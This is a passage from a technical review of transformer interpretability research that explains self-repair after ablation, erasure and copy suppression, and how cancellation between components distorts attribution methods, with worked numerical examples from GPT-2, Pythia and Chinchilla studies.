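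Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to individual neurons that normally lower the correct token's logit but lower it less after the ablation, which they call anti-erasure. When they ablated a head in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The most helpful neurons varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

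A handful of neurons doesn't account for the whole response, however. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer changed noticeably. Many changed in opposite directions, so the top few can add up to more than the layer's total repair. The top values also tend to be large because the most helpful of thousands of neurons are picked separately for each token.

### Repair through normalisation

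Ablating some of the heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B led to self-repair. That model runs the attention heads and MLP of each layer in parallel, so no attention head or MLP comes after these heads, and the repair had to come from the final normalisation.

Let $\ell$ be the clean logit, leaving out constants, and $d$ the head's direct effect with the divisor frozen. Write $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ for the divisor before and after the ablation. If nothing else changes, the new logit is

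$$\ell' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\ell - d),$$

and the total effect is

$$\ell - \ell' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\, d - \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big)\,\ell .$$

Suppose a logit is 15, a head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. Removing the head gives a new logit of 1.02 × (15 − 0.5) = 14.79, a drop of only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. If the direct effect were below about 0.29, removing the head would raise the logit.

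The divisor tends to shrink because components often write in similar directions. Removing a vector that points along their sum shortens the sum, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to lengthen it again. For a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the divisor shrank on 90.66% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with its outputs from other text, 98.75% when it was replaced with its average output, and 100% when it was replaced with zero.

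This mechanism multiplies every logit by the same factor, without another component taking over a job. It therefore can't change which of two tokens is ahead, and if the right answer was already behind, the gap widens. It also matters less for the logit differences used in IOI studies. With a logit difference of 3.56 in place of the logit of 15, the new value is 1.02 × 3.06 = 3.12. The loss is 0.44, close to the direct effect of 0.5.

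Rushing and Nanda put the share due to normalisation at perhaps 30%, and warn against treating the figure as precise. For each of the tokens with the largest direct effects, they divided the normalisation repair by the direct effect. They then capped the results between 0 and 100%, because extreme values otherwise dominated the average. But the capped average would also be 30% if normalisation repaired more than the whole direct effect on three tokens in ten and nothing on the rest. The paper also describes the figure sometimes as a share of the direct effect and sometimes as a share of the self-repair. For a head with a direct effect of 1.0 and a self-repair of 0.6, 30% would mean a normalisation repair of 0.3 by the first description and 0.18 by the second.

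Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the divisor during the ablation, which removes this source of repair. They also recommend avoiding zero ablation, which can change the length of the residual stream the most.

### Splitting the repair into parts

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair on IOI prompts into three parts: opposing heads that subtract less, a net change in all the other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation. When they zeroed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to the right name, the repair was 0.97 logits. The opposing heads accounted for 0.32 and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. Only the 0.51 could be backup behaviour, and because it is a net figure, the increases may have added up to more.

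Repair also varied with model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues compared Pythia models at a direct loss of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, leaving the logit difference slightly higher than before ablation. The 12-billion-parameter model still had a loss of about 0.38 logits. Ablations with the same effect may therefore have removed very different contributions, which makes it hard to compare heads across models by ablation.

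This trend is in tension with the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a 7-billion-parameter model. The two results don't conflict directly, though, because McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, used factual prompts and measured a single logit. To find out whether size is what matters, researchers would need to run the same experiment on both model families.

Self-repair also occurs when heads' outputs are degraded rather than deleted. In Pythia-410M, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues rounded the weights of ten of these heads to 4-bit integers, using a deliberately poor rounding scheme. The heads' contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

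### What a single ablation and a contribution each miss

Gong and colleagues measured how much the IOI backup heads distort estimates of both contribution and counterfactual effect. On their prompts, GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 2.57. Setting the three name movers to zero lowered it by 0.28, and setting the eight backups to zero lowered it by 0.30. Setting all eleven to zero lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 total from zeroing each head alone. By subtraction, zeroing the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.00 when the backups are already zeroed, and zeroing the backups lowers it by 1.02 when the name movers are already zeroed.

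| Measure | Three name movers | Eight backups |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the clean run | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Sum of the single effects | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Joint effect, other group intact | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Joint effect, other group already removed | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Single ablations understate the name movers, which contribute 2.52 but show an effect of only 0.30. They also miss the backups, whose average effect is below 0.05 per head, although removing all eight lowers the output by 1.02 once the name movers are gone. Someone who saw only the single effects would have no reason to think that one group contributed most of the output.

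The clean contributions correct the first error, with a name mover contributing 0.84 on average and a backup 0.07. But they share the second error, because one cannot infer from a contribution of 0.07 that it will triple when other heads fail, or that removing the group will then lower the output by a full logit.

The contributions after the ablation show where the repair came from. The backups' total rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The other 133 heads went from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of about 1.17. So the heads that researchers call backups supplied slightly less than half of the compensation. The rest came from heads without that label, among them the negative name movers. (These contributions use each run's own divisor, so rescaling is mixed in with the other changes.)

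Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups' response supported the output by removing the name movers while holding the backups at their clean outputs. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than it had when the backups could respond. This is about half of the 1.11 that the backups had gained, presumably because other components could still adjust.

### Finding backups by removing the primary heads first

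Wang and colleagues found the backups by looking for heads that write towards the right name after the ablation. Gong and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after the removal of a chosen primary set $S$. The score for head $u$ is the growth in that effect:

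$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}).$$

Here $z_M$ is the vector of all the logits after removing the heads in $M$, so $z_\emptyset$ is the clean one. The function $\mathcal{E}$ turns a change $v$ in the logits into a single number,

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over prompts, where $p_i$ is the clean probability of token $i$. It is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting for more. A constant added to every logit has no effect on it.

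A backup has a small effect in the intact model and a larger one after the removal, so it scores high. A head whose effect is equally large in both states scores zero. Because $\mathcal{E}$ ignores direction, a head that opposes the right answer more strongly after the removal can also score high. The change in a head's effect, before $\mathcal{E}$ turns it into a magnitude, is the sum of all the interactions, as defined in the previous section, that link the head to the primary set. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the method takes 283 runs per prompt in addition to the clean run.

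Gong and colleagues prove that some such second measurement can be necessary. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary set is intact and 0 after its removal, and let $b$ and $n$ be the activations of two other components, both equal to 1. Suppose the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{rest}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,\big]\,w,$$

where $w$ is a direction that favours the right answer. In the intact model $q = 1$, so the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is. Ablating $b$ changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. The same holds for $n$, which doesn't appear in the formula at all. Any score computed from a component's own activation, gradient and single effect must therefore rate the two equally. After the removal, $q = 0$ and the bracket equals $b$. Ablating $b$ now removes the whole of $w$, while ablating $n$ still does nothing.

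The proof covers only those three kinds of information. A clean run can contain other clues, as it does in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly they attend from the last position to "Mary", with no ablation, and this separated the backups from other heads with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.96. This method works if a researcher already knows what name movers attend to. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93.

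Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The best standard attribution method applied to the intact model reached 0.665, and single ablation reached 0.603. Measuring effects only after the removal gave 0.758, because heads that matter both before and after it also rank near the top. When Gong and colleagues applied the same before-and-after subtraction to a gradient method, it reached 0.938, so most of the gain seems to come from comparing the two states.

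Similarly damaging ablations of other heads did not bring out the same backups. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in lost logit difference, overall change in the output, and depth in the network. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either. With the normalisation divisors frozen, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, other heads lost theirs, and the AUC rose to 0.983.

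The high AUC makes the method look better than it is, for two reasons. Only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, and the method ranks only four of them in its top eight. The labels also come from ablating the same three name movers, which gives an ablation-based method an advantage. To address the second problem, Gong and colleagues built another reference list using only attention patterns, copying behaviour and clean contributions. The method reached an AUC of 0.983 on that list, which has only five heads.

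Its main limitation is that the analyst has to supply the set of primary heads. Supplying only one of the three name movers gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered it to 0.74. Choosing the set by single ablations would be risky because they understate the importance of heads that have backups. Clean contributions are a better starting point when the primary heads write directly to the output, as name movers do.

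Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, using three prompt formats for each group. They compared each head's score with the amount of repair it carried, which they measured by holding the head at its clean output. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. The score identifies backup name movers well, but so far it is a weak predictor of repair in general.

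### Why a model would have backups

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains the network to work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without dropout or any similar technique. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may strengthen it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, without direct evidence, that training updates sometimes break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can tolerate the loss.

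Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup behaviour may be a by-product of how layers normally work, with each layer reading the current prediction and improving it where it can. Several heads can copy a name, and once the earliest one does so, less is left for later heads to improve. When they fed the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names. On more varied text, the backups sometimes copy names without any ablation. "Backup" may therefore be a better description of a head's role in one task than of its behaviour in general.

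Real backups respond gradually to partial ablation, which fits this account. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers' outputs down by a quarter, which removes about 0.63 of contribution, the logit difference fell by only 0.08, so compensation began while the name movers were still mostly working. By contrast, the toy function that McGrath and colleagues use to illustrate self-repair acts as a switch, which outputs nothing while the first component has its normal value and supplies the full amount otherwise. The gradual response also agrees with the view of Ahmad and colleagues that compensation reflects an opposition between components already present in the clean model.

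Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that induction heads, and heads that attend to the previous token, don't appear to be self-repaired. They suggest that a model may always need these basic operations and so have particular heads dedicated to them. But Gong and colleagues found that their score agreed with measured repair about as well for induction heads (0.19) as for name movers (0.20), so models may also compensate somewhat for the loss of induction heads.

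## Cancellation: when one component undoes another

Part of the repair after an ablation comes from components that stop lowering the right answer's score. In the clean run, their negative contributions offset some of what other components wrote. A small output can therefore mean either that the components wrote little or that they wrote a lot in opposite directions.

Suppose component A contributes 3 to the logit difference and component B comes later. Cancellation can arise in three ways:

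- **Independent opposition.** B contributes −2.7 whatever A does.
- **Erasure.** B reads A's output and writes −0.9 times that output, which also comes to −2.7.
- **Offsetting effects without an opposing write.** B would contribute 4.0 if A were absent, but A's output draws B's attention away from the right name, so B contributes only 1.3. Both components support the right answer, yet A's direct effect of 3 and its indirect effect of −2.7 nearly cancel.

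Zero ablation gives these results:

| Case | A's contribution | B's contribution | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent opposition | 3 | −2.7 | 3 | −2.7 | 0.3 |
| B erases A's output | 3 | −2.7 | 0.3 | −2.7 | 0.3 |
| A holds B back | 3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.3 |

Independent opposition and erasure produce the same contributions, so decomposing the clean run can't distinguish them. Ablating A can, because the output falls by 3 if B is independent but by only 0.3 if B is an eraser, which then has nothing left to remove. Removing the eraser raises the output by 2.7. Ablating A has the same effect under erasure as when A holds B back, but the contributions differ between those two cases.

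The interaction between A and B (the joint effect minus the sum of the two single effects) is 2.7 in both of the last two rows. A positive interaction does not by itself show that two components are redundant, because an eraser and the component it erases also interact positively.

McGrath and colleagues capture erasure in a toy model. A component has the value $x$, which normally equals the input $u$, and the output is

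$$y = x + f(x, u).$$

They ask which functions $f$ would make the output independent of $x$, so that setting $x$ to zero has no effect. One answer is $f = -x$, which erases the component and keeps the output at 0. The example above uses $f = -0.9x$, which erases most of it. Another answer is the switch from the previous section, which keeps the output at $u$. The total effect of $x$ is zero in both cases, but the clean contributions of $x$ and $f$ are $u$ and $-u$ with erasure, and $u$ and 0 with the switch.

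McGrath and colleagues also see erasure in the Chinchilla model's late MLP layers, which lowered the top answer's logit less after an ablation. They note that such a layer may have no clear meaning in terms of the prompt, because it responds to the model's own intermediate results. But their evidence concerns only the logit, and a later layer can lower a logit without removing anything from the residual stream. Suppose the logit is the sum of a vector's two entries and A writes $(3, 0)$. B contributes $-2.7$ to the logit whether it writes $(-2.7, 0)$ or $(0, -2.7)$. The first removes most of A's vector, while the second leaves all of it for later components to read.

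### A head whose output disappears

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) looked for erasure in the residual stream itself. They define erasure as happening when one component writes a vector, later components use it, and another component then reads it and writes its negative. Earlier researchers had suggested that models might do this to free up space, since a transformer has far more neurons and head outputs than the residual stream has dimensions. Janiak, Rager and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream.

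To track a component's output $b$ through the stream, they used the projection ratio,

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{\langle a, b\rangle}{\|b\|^2},$$

where $a$ is the state of the stream at some later point. The ratio is 1 if the stream contains all of $b$ and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. In the two-entry example, the ratio for A's vector is 0.1 after B writes $(-2.7, 0)$ and 1 after B writes $(0, -2.7)$.

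The clearest case was head 2 in layer 0, or head 0.2. Across 300 random samples of training text, the median ratio for its output was about 1 right after the head wrote it, stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently reduced head 0.2's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it. The middle half of the cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so the heads sometimes removed more than head 0.2 had written.

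These six heads might have written the same vectors even without head 0.2's output, in which case their opposition would be independent. Janiak and colleagues tested this by subtracting head 0.2's output from the input the six heads copy from, while leaving it in the residual stream. This raised the ratio after layer 2 from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on the heads reading what head 0.2 wrote.

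Erasure makes the individual terms of direct logit attribution misleading, even though they still add up to the logit. If head 0.2's vector happens to point towards some token, the head appears to raise that token's logit, and the erasing heads appear to lower it. Janiak and colleagues measured this on 30 text samples, using the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens at each position. They compared head 0.2's contribution with the part of the erasing heads' contribution that came from reading head 0.2. The correlation was −0.70, and this part was about −0.61 for every 1.0 contributed by head 0.2. If the erasing heads wrote an exact negative copy, the correlation would be much closer to −1, so they must also write something else in response to head 0.2.

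Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts to exploit the problem. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", after which the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits. Direct logit attribution attributes a substantial share of this preference to head 0.2. But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its contribution hardly changed, while the same replacement strongly affected the contributions of four other heads with high scores. Head 0.2 evidently pushes the output towards "bottom" whatever the text is about, so it can't be using the sentence about the cupboard to predict the ending.

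This experiment shows that the head's output is nearly constant, but not that it is erased. A constant output that nothing removed would give the same result, and it would still raise the logit for "bottom" on every prompt. Both runs also measured only the head's contribution, not the model's actual logits. The evidence that the head has little net influence comes from the erasure measurements. Together, the two findings explain why the attribution misleads. Janiak and colleagues recommend combining direct logit attribution with patching, and averaging contributions over prompts with different right answers, which cancels a constant push towards one token. They studied one head in one small model, so they could not say how common erasure is.

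### Copy suppression

The negative name movers of the IOI circuit lower the score of the right name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, on ordinary text, and found that it does the following:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 matches this prediction with the earlier occurrence of "love" and attends to it.
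3. The head writes against "love", which leaves more probability for other words, including "war".

The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head lowered most. They also used each token's output direction as the head's query, to imitate a confident prediction of that token. In 95.7% of cases, the best match among all possible keys was the same token. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and ran the model on text resembling GPT-2's training data. By their measure, which compares the model's output distributions, this preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect.

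In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", and the head suppresses that prediction because "Mary" has already appeared. This counts against the right answer, which on this task is a repeated word. On text in general, the head lowers the model's loss, often by suppressing a repetition that would have been wrong. Removing its direct effect turned the model from overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration may be a side effect rather than the reason such heads develop. Either way, a negative contribution on a narrow task is poor evidence that a component is defective.

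The mechanism also explains why ablating the name movers weakens the negative heads. Without the name movers, the stream carries a weaker prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and subtract less from its score. To see how much of the self-repair this accounts for, McDougall and colleagues compared each later component's contribution before the ablation, $c_k$, with its contribution afterwards, $c'_k$:

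$$\text{share of self-repair}_k = \frac{c'_k - c_k}{\sum_j (c'_j - c_j)} .$$

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together had a 39% share of the net change. Components that became less helpful reduce the net change, which increases the other components' shares. The 39% is therefore not these heads' share of all the increases.

Backup name movers respond to the same ablation in the opposite way from the negative heads. When the name movers copy "Mary", the negative heads attend to "Mary" more and the backups attend to it less. Ablating the name movers reverses both effects, so the negative heads suppress less and the backups copy more. Both changes raise the logit difference, but they seem to depend on different information. McDougall and colleagues removed the output direction for "Mary" from the name movers' output, only in the input to the later heads' queries. Most of the backups hardly changed, so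 they must respond mainly to something else the name movers write. Even for the negative heads, the predicted name explained only part of the response.

Self-repair can also offset the loss of a suppressing head. When head 10.7 lowers a word's score in the residual stream, head 11.10 has less to suppress. If we ablate head 10.7 alone, head 11.10 suppresses the word more, so the ablation can understate how strongly head 10.7 opposes the prediction.

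### Is self-repair the release of an existing opposition?

Ahmad and colleagues propose a similar general explanation, in which components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the ablated component in the clean run, and the ablation only releases that opposition. To test this, they gradually varied a component's signal on the dose scale introduced earlier, where +1 is its normal activation and −1 is its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value.

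They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They set the core to a series of doses. At each dose they measured the effect of a later unit by replacing its activation with the one it had on the matching statement, where they had given the core the mirror-image dose. Between +1 and −1, the effect roughly followed a straight line,

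$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose, "own" is the unit's effect when the core is at the midpoint, and $\gamma$ measures how much the core's signal changes that effect. A unit with a negative $\gamma$ is a counterweight, because it supports the verdict more as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive $\gamma$ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

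Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. One neuron in the last layer of Qwen had a midpoint effect of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. The fitted line gives an effect of −2.95 in the clean run and −0.63 with the core fully reversed. The neuron opposes the verdict throughout this range, but less strongly as the core is reversed, which is the behaviour Ahmad and colleagues have in mind.

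They also tested the IOI circuit, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in the two layers after the core responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two heads barely responded. The response of head 11.10 was curved, but it became linear and nearly four times as steep when they also swapped the output of head 10.7. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that one suppressor affects the other.

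The model's weights give some independent support. Among the ten IOI heads, those whose query weights aligned more closely with what the name movers write tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlation 0.82). Key and value weights showed no such relationship. We would expect this pattern if the name movers mainly affect where later heads attend. In the true/false task, a similar alignment score correlated with the strength of the slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), but it correlated about as well with the units' clean effects, so this result doesn't show that the weights determine the slope specifically.

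The explanation works well for head 10.7, which opposes the right name in the clean run and opposes it less after the ablation. It is less convincing for self-repair in general, because a negative slope doesn't imply opposition. In the examples at the start of this section, suppose A outputs 3 at a dose of +1 and 0 at a dose of 0. The eraser then contributes $0 - 2.7\lambda$, and the component that A holds back contributes $4 - 2.7\lambda$. Both slopes are the same, but only the eraser opposes the output in the clean run. The other component already supports the output and supports it more when A is removed, which is close to what researchers mean by a backup.

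Ahmad and colleagues' own results include such cases. One attention unit in Mistral, with a midpoint effect of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, supports the verdict by about 0.22 in the clean run. Head 10.0 is one of the three name movers, so it helps the correct name in the clean run, but it also counts as a counterweight. For components like these, ablation increases the support they already give instead of removing opposition.

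The straight-line fit is meant to rule out the possibility that a component switches on when the core fails. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at +½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. But joining the neighbouring measurements predicted them better, so the test shows that the response is smooth but not that it is linear. The fits also average over hundreds of statement pairs, and the average could rise smoothly even if a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results don't rule out components that are nearly uncoupled in the clean run and activate only under ablation.

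Ordinary ablations can also fall outside the range where the response is linear. For 40% of the IOI sentence pairs, replacing head 9.6's output with its average amounted to a dose above +1 or below −1, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Responses levelled off at the more extreme doses.

The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays also does not describe models in general. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output directions promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "wrong". They fixed this selection before running any doses, which guards against picking convenient results, but units without such a vocabulary might behave differently. The work is a preprint, and it does not establish whether the pattern holds beyond these two tasks, for example when a model writes longer answers.

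#### Two estimates of the role of normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues report that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the increase in a compensating unit's effect, whereas Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30% of self-repair to it, but their experiments differed. Rushing and Nanda ablated whole attention heads, which tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations of one or two neurons with their activations on the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm and can increase it at large doses.

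The 4.5% is the highest value among three featured neurons in three models, measured at an extreme dose of −7. At a dose of −1, the highest was 0.6%. Their strongest argument, which doesn't depend on these percentages, is that several neurons went from opposing the verdict to supporting it at large enough doses. Multiplying every output by the same positive factor can't reverse a sign. None of this applies to ordinary ablations, for which Ahmad and colleagues themselves recommend freezing the divisor.

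### How cancellation defeats gradient estimates

A component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel is hard for attribution patching to detect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *AtP* that the gradient combines the direct route to the output with all the indirect ones. If the direct and indirect parts are large and opposite, a small relative error in one can be as large as the total effect. The paper uses "contribution" for the size of a component's total effect.

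In the erasure example, A's total effect is 3 − 2.7 = 0.3. A real eraser contains nonlinear operations, so its response to a small change in A may differ from its response to A's removal. Suppose the factor estimated from a small change is −0.99 instead of −0.9. The estimated indirect effect is then −2.97, an error of 10%, but the estimated total effect is 0.03, a tenth of the true value.

Such errors matter because researchers often use attribution patching to decide which components to test by actually patching them. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, far too many to patch one by one. Patching a component corrects any overestimate of its effect, but researchers may never patch a component whose estimated effect is near zero.

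Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's output. This is equivalent to holding that layer at its clean output. The score is

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\,\text{estimate for } k \text{ with layer } \ell \text{ blocked}\,\big| .$$

Suppose A is in layer 1 of a four-layer model and its eraser is in layer 3. Blocking layer 3 leaves only A's direct route and gives an estimate of 3. Blocking layer 2 or layer 4 leaves the estimate at 0.03, and blocking layer 1 gives 0 because that is A's own layer. The sum is 3.06, and dividing by $L - 1 = 3$ gives a score of 1.02. Dividing by $L - 1$ instead of $L$ makes up for the zero from the component's own layer, so a component with only a direct effect of 3 still scores 3.

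A score of 1.02 is well above A's true total effect of 0.3, so it isn't an estimate of that effect, though it is acceptable for selecting candidates for patching. The boost also shrinks as models get deeper, because only one of the many estimates blocks the eraser. In a 40-layer model, the same component would score about 0.11, still more than three times the original 0.03. If erasers in several layers each cancel part of A's contribution, blocking one of them removes only part of the cancellation. The method requires $L$ more backward passes than ordinary attribution patching.

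To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for three components that GradDrop had moved sharply up the ranking. This ratio is 10 in the erasure example. Two of the components had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

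On one task with a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, most of the improvement for attention components came from correcting for saturated attention rather than for cancellation. Attention is saturated when a head gives nearly all its weight to one position, which leaves the gradient close to zero. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. They also take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompts, because otherwise a component that raises the output by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest would score zero.

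*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects the estimates with a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes as the activation moves. This takes more compute, so the method can reserve it for components that a diagnostic score flags as unreliable. Flagging 7.0% of the components in Pythia-410M reduced the median error by 10.1%, and flagging 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B reduced it by 30.1%. The median reflects the typical component, so these figures don't measure how well the correction works for the rare ones with large effects that nearly cancel.

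Even a perfect estimate of A's total effect would be 0.3, the same as for a component that writes 0.3 and has none of it erased. Ablating A while holding B at its clean output distinguishes the two cases, because the output then falls by 3 rather than 0.3.

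## Components that act only through others

Erasure leaves a component with a large contribution and a small effect. Conversely, a component may contribute nothing to the right answer's score, but replacing it makes the score drop sharply because the component changes other components' outputs.

### Earlier positions and early layers

GPT-2 small computes its prediction from the residual stream at the last token position, and direct logit attribution adds up only the vectors at that position. A component's output at any earlier position therefore contributes exactly zero. Only attention heads move information between positions, so that output can affect the prediction only through at least one later head, which may copy it or attend to different positions because of it.

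Early layers contribute little even at the last position. In the example sentence, the last token is "to", and the layers at that position cannot favor "Mary" over "John" until some head has brought information about the names there. The early layers' outputs matter because every later layer takes them as input. This explains why McGrath and colleagues found large total effects and almost no direct effects in the early layers of Chinchilla.

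Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they knocked out the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time. The model still did the IOI task well unless the layer they knocked out was the first. When they removed all the MLP layers after the first, the model could not do the task, so the later layers matter jointly even though the model can do the task without any one of them.

### A gate in numbers

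Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two earlier positions. Component V writes a value of 5 at one of them, and the value at the other is 0. The head puts a weight of 0.8 on V's position, so its output is 0.8 × 5 = 4. Another component, G, affects the weight by writing into the head's query. When we replace G's output, the weight falls to 0.2 and the head's output falls to 1.

G's effect is 4 − 1 = 3. If we decompose the output with the attention weights frozen, V contributes 4 and G contributes 0.

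Setting V's value to zero lowers the output by 4, so the two effects add up to 7 although the output is 4. As with the squaring neuron, both effects include the part of the output that requires both components, which here is three of the four units. Freezing the attention assigns those three units to V.

G's contribution is no longer zero if the target is the lead in match score that V's position has over the other position. With two positions, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to a lead of ln 4, or about 1.39. Replacing G changes the lead to −ln 4, so G contributed 2 ln 4, or about 2.77, relative to its replacement.

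### How the S-inhibition heads work

The S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit are a real example of components that act only through others. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads with a direct effect on the logits, and found only a few in the last layers, mainly the name movers and negative name movers. They then looked for heads that influence the name movers, and found the S-inhibition heads.

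The name movers' queries were the natural place to look, because the name movers compute them at the last position, after "John" has been repeated. GPT-2 small processes text from left to right, so the vectors at "Mary" and the first "John" can't contain information about the repetition.

Wang and colleagues tested this route with path patching. They replaced what an earlier head sends to the name movers' queries with what it sends on a sentence with three different names, then recomputed everything after the name movers. Patching any one of the four S-inhibition heads significantly reduced the logit difference. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

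The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. They pass on both the name and the position to avoid, and the position matters more. They get the position from heads at the second "John" that detect the repetition. When Wang and colleagues patched those heads with outputs indicating a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used outputs from a sentence that repeats a different name at the same positions, it fell by less than 8% as much.

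Direct logit attribution assigns no contribution to what the repetition detectors write at the second "John", because it measures only what is written at the last position. An S-inhibition head does write at the last position, but a signal for the position of "John" needn't directly raise either name's logit.

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, suggests why a model might solve the task this way. The model could instead copy both names to the last position and then delete "John", but cancelling a vector precisely is hard. Steering attention away from "John" avoids copying the name.

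Knowing about the gate also helped Wang and colleagues construct inputs that cause errors, by adding a sentence that repeats the right name. In one example, a sentence saying that Mary had a good day comes between the part where she and John go to the store and the part where John gives the milk away. With such additions, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the extra sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

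### What decompositions recover

Methods differ in how much of a gate they can detect. For the numerical example, they give:

| Method | V, which wrote the value | G, which set the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the output, attention frozen | 4 | 0 |
| CD-T, with each component as the relevant part in turn | 2.5 | 0 |
| Contribution to the lead in match score | 0 | 2.77 |
| Effect on the output | 4 | 3 |

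**Freezing attention.** Information flow routes and the 2025 attribution graphs recover what a head copied and from where, but not why it attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues write that this omission made the original attribution graphs useless for many prompts (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025). One such prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph correctly had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it didn't show how the model picked that word out of all the others.

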